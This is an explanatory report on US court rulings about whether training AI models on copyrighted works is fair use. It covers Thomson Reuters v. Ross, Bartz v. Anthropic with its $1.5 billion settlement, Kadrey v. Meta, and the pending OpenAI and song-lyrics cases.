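The appeal judges had the licensing argument before them. Bibas had accepted a version of it, and a brief from the AI Coalition for Data Integrity argued that Ross had undermined an established market for training data. But an appeals court can uphold a ruling without adopting every reason the trial judge gave. Bibas's 2025 opinion gives publishers clearer support for counting lost training fees as market harm than the holding of the appeal does, but it does not bind other judges.

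### Objections to the ruling

Dave Hansen argued in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine and done fair use a disservice. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence when its idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the words would in effect give someone ownership of the idea. The Authors Alliance is a non-profit that supports wide access to authors' work.

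Bibas had rejected the merger argument because a point of law can be expressed in many ways. Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) replied that he had misunderstood the doctrine, and that the headnotes were mostly judges' own words with some basic paraphrasing. Almost any fact can be expressed in several ways, so merger would hardly ever apply if Bibas's reasoning were followed strictly. Westlaw's instructions to its editors support the group's objection. Editors are supposed to generally follow the court's language, put accuracy first and keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, which leaves limited room for creativity.

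But the 2,243 headnotes in this case do not fit the description of copied judicial text very well. Bibas chose them because the memo questions matched the headnotes and differed from the opinions, so the headnotes had to differ from the opinions too. He had also said that a headnote repeating a judge's words exactly could be copyrighted, but the Third Circuit did not decide that question.

Ross had also warned of a private monopoly over the law. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, supported Thomson Reuters in the appeal, and Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in ‘Thomson Reuters v. Ross’ Case* presented this as proof that competitors can write their own headnotes. But because LexisNexis writes its own headnotes, it also benefits from a ruling that protects them.

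The criticism about fair use is more relevant to other AI developers. Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found it "puzzling" that Bibas called the use non-transformative while accepting that the system's output did not reproduce the headnotes. Ross's copying was closer than any chatbot's to the "nonexpressive" copying that Sag had defended in 2009, and Ross still lost. If the Third Circuit is right, keeping copied text out of the output does not protect a developer whose product does the same job as the original.

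The Authors Alliance told the Third Circuit that Bibas's reasoning could discourage artists who sketch famous paintings and researchers who copy documents to extract facts, according to IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025). Most of them seem unlikely to be affected, because they are not building a replacement for what they copy. The court's remark about ease is a greater risk, since researchers often copy for convenience.

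### What it means for generative AI

Bibas noted in 2025 that the case before him involved only non-generative AI, and Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's system created no new expression. Debevoise expected the analysis to "play out very differently" for a generative model. But an article published by Mondaq argued that many of Bibas's findings did not depend on whether the system was generative. After the appeal, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, took a similar view in Kevin Madigan's post *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

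How worried AI developers should be depends on how a judge describes a model's purpose. A developer will say that it copies novels to learn patterns in language, which is a very different purpose from reading them. Ross made much the same argument about headnotes, but the court focused on the purpose of the finished product. If a judge does the same with a music generator trained on commercial recordings, its purpose will seem closer to that of the recordings, because people pay to listen to both. The comparison is weaker for a general chatbot, which people use to write emails and computer code as well as stories. Ross, by contrast, had one product with one use, and its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw.

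The court's point about convenience also applies only in part to other AI developers. Ross had a free substitute for the headnotes, whereas OpenAI told the House of Lords committee that it needed to use copyrighted works. Anthropic's wish to avoid the "slog" of buying books is closer to the convenience that the Third Circuit refused to excuse.

Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Most of the suits against generative AI companies are in California and New York, where judges may follow it but don't have to. In *Ross*, the Third Circuit decided only the two questions Bibas had sent it, and left the claims over the other headnotes and any damages to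 the Delaware court.

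## Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, two rulings for AI training on different grounds

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training a generative model was fair use. On 23 June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train its Claude models on books. On 25 June, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. The judges disagreed mainly about market harm, particularly sales that authors might lose to AI-written books that copy nothing from theirs.

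### Three kinds of copy in the Anthropic case

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic argued that it had copied their books for a single purpose, training. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California divided the copying into three uses and applied the four fair use factors to each. In the table, "for" means that a factor favoured Anthropic.

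| Use | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount taken | Market harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies for training | for | against | for | for | fair |
| Scans of purchased print books | for | against | for | neutral | fair |
| Library of pirated books | against | against | against | against | not fair |

The authors did not allege that Claude had ever shown a user text that infringed their books, and much of Alsup's reasoning about training depended on this. He assumed in their favour that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. But Anthropic used software to filter what users typed and what they received, and Alsup compared this filtering to Google's limits on snippets. He wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if infringing text had reached users.

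The authors compared training a model to teaching a person to read and write, and said they should be able to forbid such training. Alsup thought the comparison helped Anthropic, because people may have to pay for a book but do not pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He called the training "exceedingly transformative". He distinguished Judge Bibas's ruling against Ross because Ross's search tool did not generate text, and preferred a 2014 New York decision, *White v. West*. That case concerned searchable databases of lawyers' briefs, so it also gives limited support to a tool that does generate text.

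Alsup gave more consideration to the authors' argument that Anthropic did not need their books. He accepted that the company could have paid staff to write good examples instead. But training a model takes billions of words, and he required only that the copying be "reasonably necessary". The court in *Ross* was stricter and refused to excuse copying that merely saved effort.

Alsup found the scans fair for a narrower reason, which was that each one replaced a paper copy Anthropic had bought and nobody outside the company received it. Publishers might have charged more for a digital edition, but he held that copyright does not include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. Buying and scanning print copies therefore gives developers a fairly cheap, lawful way to obtain books.

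Anthropic argued that its pirate downloads were also a step towards training. Alsup disagreed because the company had kept the files, including books it had decided not to train on, as a general library that hundreds of engineers could copy from. He doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it deleted the file straight after training, but he did not need to decide that. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages. Anthropic's later purchases of the same books might reduce the damages but would not excuse the downloads.

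### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of other owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, which expanded the case from a handful of books to hundreds of thousands. The trial was due in December, according to Courthouse News, but the parties settled in late August. When Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September, he said, "I don't see how you can get a better deal." He has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

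The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the number of works at 482,460, so Anthropic is paying about $3,109 per work before fees. That is roughly four times the usual minimum for statutory damages and 2% of the maximum.

| | Per work | For 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Usual statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
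| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Statutory maximum, for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic's victory on training gave it no defence to these claims, and the owners did not have to prove that they had lost any money. A jury would have set the damages, and even $10,000 per work would have come to $4.8 billion. In June, Alsup had put the company's revenue at just over $1 billion a year. The authors also had reasons to settle. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision that let them sue as a group, and an appeal court might have cut a very large award as unconstitutional. Martínez-Olguín cited these risks in rejecting complaints that the settlement was too small.

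She also cut the lawyers' fees to about $102 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). That leaves about $2,900 per work before other costs, and many authors will share that money with their publishers. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91% of the works.

*Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) described the payment as following the use of pirated copies to train Claude. Anthropic has told the court that it used no part of LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror to train any model it released commercially. Either way, the claims heading for trial concerned how the company obtained and kept the books, so the settlement is poor evidence of what a training licence is worth. It covers only copying up to 25 August 2025, and owners can still sue over Claude's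 output or anything Anthropic does later. The company must also destroy the pirated files. Because the case settled, the Ninth Circuit never reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

### Why Meta won

Chhabria heard *Kadrey* in the same court as *Bartz*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The thirteen plaintiffs included Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz. Like Alsup, Chhabria found training highly transformative, because people use Meta's Llama models to edit emails, translate and write code, whereas they read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education.

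Chhabria rejected a central part of the developers' comparison with Google Books, the claim that training extracts only unprotected patterns. Those patterns are word choice, word order and syntax, which he described as how people express ideas. He wrote that Google's search tool would have worked equally well on books full of gibberish, but that a language model needs good writing. This favored the authors under the second fair use factor, which rarely decides a case.

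He also disagreed with Alsup about piracy. Meta had downloaded the books to train Llama, so Chhabria judged the downloads by that purpose. Calling them piracy "begs the question", he wrote, because a court considering fair use has to decide whether the copying was unlawful. Under this approach Anthropic would have had a better chance of defending its downloads, though it would still have needed to explain why it kept books it did not train on. Chhabria left the dispute over Meta's uploads for later.

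Because the first factor favoured Meta so strongly, the authors needed to win decisively on market harm. They argued that Llama could reproduce their text and that Meta had cost them licence fees, and Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". They might have won by arguing market dilution, but they had not mentioned it in their complaint or their own motion for summary judgment.

Meta's expert testified that Llama 3's release had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books shortly afterwards. The plaintiffs replied with an expert report that briefly discussed AI-written books "flooding Amazon". Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with the plaintiffs' books, how many sales they took, and how much of the loss came from training on copyrighted books. The plaintiffs had no evidence on any of these points. Meta had the burden of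 proving fair use, but the only real evidence about sales was its own. Chhabria stressed that his ruling bound only the thirteen plaintiffs and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

### The case for market dilution

The US Copyright Office had endorsed the theory in a pre-publication report on AI training, released on 9 May 2025. It argued that thousands of AI-written romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones on which the model had trained. The office admitted that the theory was legally new. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) summarised the office's view as being that some training may be fair use and some may not. The White House dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, a day after the release. Courts can consider the report but do not have to follow it.

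Chhabria started from the purpose of copyright, which is to encourage people to create by letting them earn money from their work. A model trained on books lets anyone produce competing books with very little time or skill. An AI-written romance can take a sale from a human-written one even if the two have no sentence in common. A single imitator can do only limited damage, but a model can produce millions of works. Chhabria therefore thought this dilution of the market could outweigh even a highly transformative purpose.

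In Kadrey, Judge Chhabria expected AI-generated works to hurt some markets more than others. They might hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie's books, but could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. News articles and gardening guides seemed more vulnerable than literary novels, because readers care less about who wrote their news or practical advice.

The theory is difficult to prove, partly because Chhabria asked how authors would fare if developers had trained their models without copyrighted books, not how they would fare if language models did not exist. A model trained on old books and other free text might also flood the market, and in that case the copying would have caused only part of the harm. He presumed that such a model would lag well behind, since developers themselves say that books improve their models.

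### Schoolchildren and lawful competition

Alsup had assumed that the same prediction was correct, but he compared the authors' complaint to objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright exists to encourage original works, "not to protect authors against competition".

Chhabria called Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching children to write "inapt", because teaching a child does not give one person the means to generate countless books. He was right about the difference in scale, but Alsup's conclusion does not depend on the analogy, because it also rests on *Sega v. Accolade*, a case about game code. Accolade's games competed with Sega's, but the Ninth Circuit did not count this competition against Accolade, whose games did not use Sega's creative expression. Under Alsup's reasoning, a chatbot's novel that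 takes no protected expression from an existing novel is also a lawful competitor.

Meta made this objection, and Matthew Sag had made it in a 2024 article that Chhabria cited. The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) also centers on it, and its first part is subtitled "Competition Is Not Infringement".

Chhabria answered that Accolade had copied Sega's program only to reach its functional parts, whereas a language model writes better because it has learned from authors' expression. This distinguishes *Sega*, but if benefiting from expression were enough to make competition unlawful, the rule would also cover novelists, who learn from other people's novels and owe them nothing for it. Novelists don't make full copies of thousands of books to learn from them, however, so Chhabria's argument is stronger if it relies on the copying as well as the learning.

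The judges' remaining disagreement is about which losses the fourth factor covers. The statute refers to the effect of "the use" on the market for a work, and the use here is the copying for training. Read literally, the statute covers sales lost to any book the copying made possible. Alsup counted a loss only if it came from something copyright reserves to the author, which does not include a genre or a subject. His reading fits the earlier cases better, but none of them involved a machine that could write. Chhabria's view that market dilution counts did not decide *Kadrey*, since Meta won, and neither ruling binds other courts.

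### What each judge said about lost licence fees

Unlike Bibas in *Ross*, both judges refused to count lost training fees as market harm. Anthropic had argued that the cost of negotiating with so many owners would keep a licensing market from developing. Alsup assumed that one could develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to exploit it. Chhabria rejected the claimed harm as circular, because authors lose fees only if training requires a license, and declined to decide whether a market existed.

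Chhabria nevertheless expected developers to pay for licences if they lost on market dilution. He thought publishers could collect the necessary rights from their authors and license many books at once. He called Meta's warning that an adverse ruling would halt the technology "nonsense", and noted that the company expected its generative AI to earn $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. In his view, lost licence fees could not prove market harm, but such fees would be the usual remedy once authors had proved harm in another way.

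### Reactions in 2025

Developers won on training in both cases, but few commentators treated the rulings as equivalent. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called Alsup one of the most thoughtful judges on technology and described his approach to the issues as "somewhat nuanced". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Meta, thought Alsup got fair use right and objected to Chhabria's dilution theory.

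The Authors Guild disagreed with Alsup about training but welcomed his ruling on piracy, because statutory damages on millions of books could be very high. The settlement soon confirmed this. Many lawyers read *Kadrey* as a guide for future plaintiffs, since Chhabria had listed the evidence he wanted to see. That reading was reasonable, but it depended on other judges accepting dilution as a form of market harm.

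### The OpenAI motions in New York

Summary judgment motions before Judge Sidney Stein in the New York cases against OpenAI and Microsoft now test these theories on different facts. Chhabria thought news was one of the markets most exposed to dilution. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, the news publishers also complain about what the chatbot shows its users.

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, a billion chats would contain about 1,200, too few to replace many subscriptions. However, the figure comes from a party to the case and depends on what the expert counted as verbatim. If it is accurate, the publishers will need to argue market dilution or lost licence fees to show large-scale harm from training. Their general position is that OpenAI and Microsoft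 want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

The sums at stake are larger than in *Bartz*. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If every work qualified for the $750 minimum, the total would be $8.1 billion.

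On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, as Hendrix reported. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and the film-maker Ken Burns joined briefs for the plaintiffs, while library associations and technology groups supported the defendants. The US government has also backed OpenAI and Microsoft, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Its opinion carries weight but does not bind him.

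On 30 October, OpenAI published extracts from 20 favourable briefs, several of which attack market dilution. One was by Sag, whom Hendrix lists as supporting neither party. OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. According to Rijo, the foundation told Stein that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. Like Alsup, the foundation considered each use separately. Under a ruling that did the same, OpenAI could win on training and still owe publishers money for its answers.

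### The song lyrics case against Anthropic

*Concord v. Anthropic*, before Judge Eumi Lee in California, also covers both training and output. In March 2026, Universal, Concord and other music publishers asked her to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs through both, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied in April that the training was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Song lyrics are short enough for a chatbot to reproduce in full in one answer, and websites already pay to display them. The publishers can therefore point to direct substitution in an existing market, which the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* could not do.

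At a daylong hearing on 21 October, Lee seemed open to the defence, suggesting that "mash-up" lyrics generated by Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that at a second hearing, apparently on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute. Her remarks suggest that she may rule differently on different outputs, but judges often test arguments at hearings and later accept them.

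In early November, a California judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and Dario Amodei over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Those claims belong to a separate suit, and their dismissal did not settle the fair use dispute over the 499 songs. At the start of December 2026, the fair use motions before Lee and Stein were still pending.
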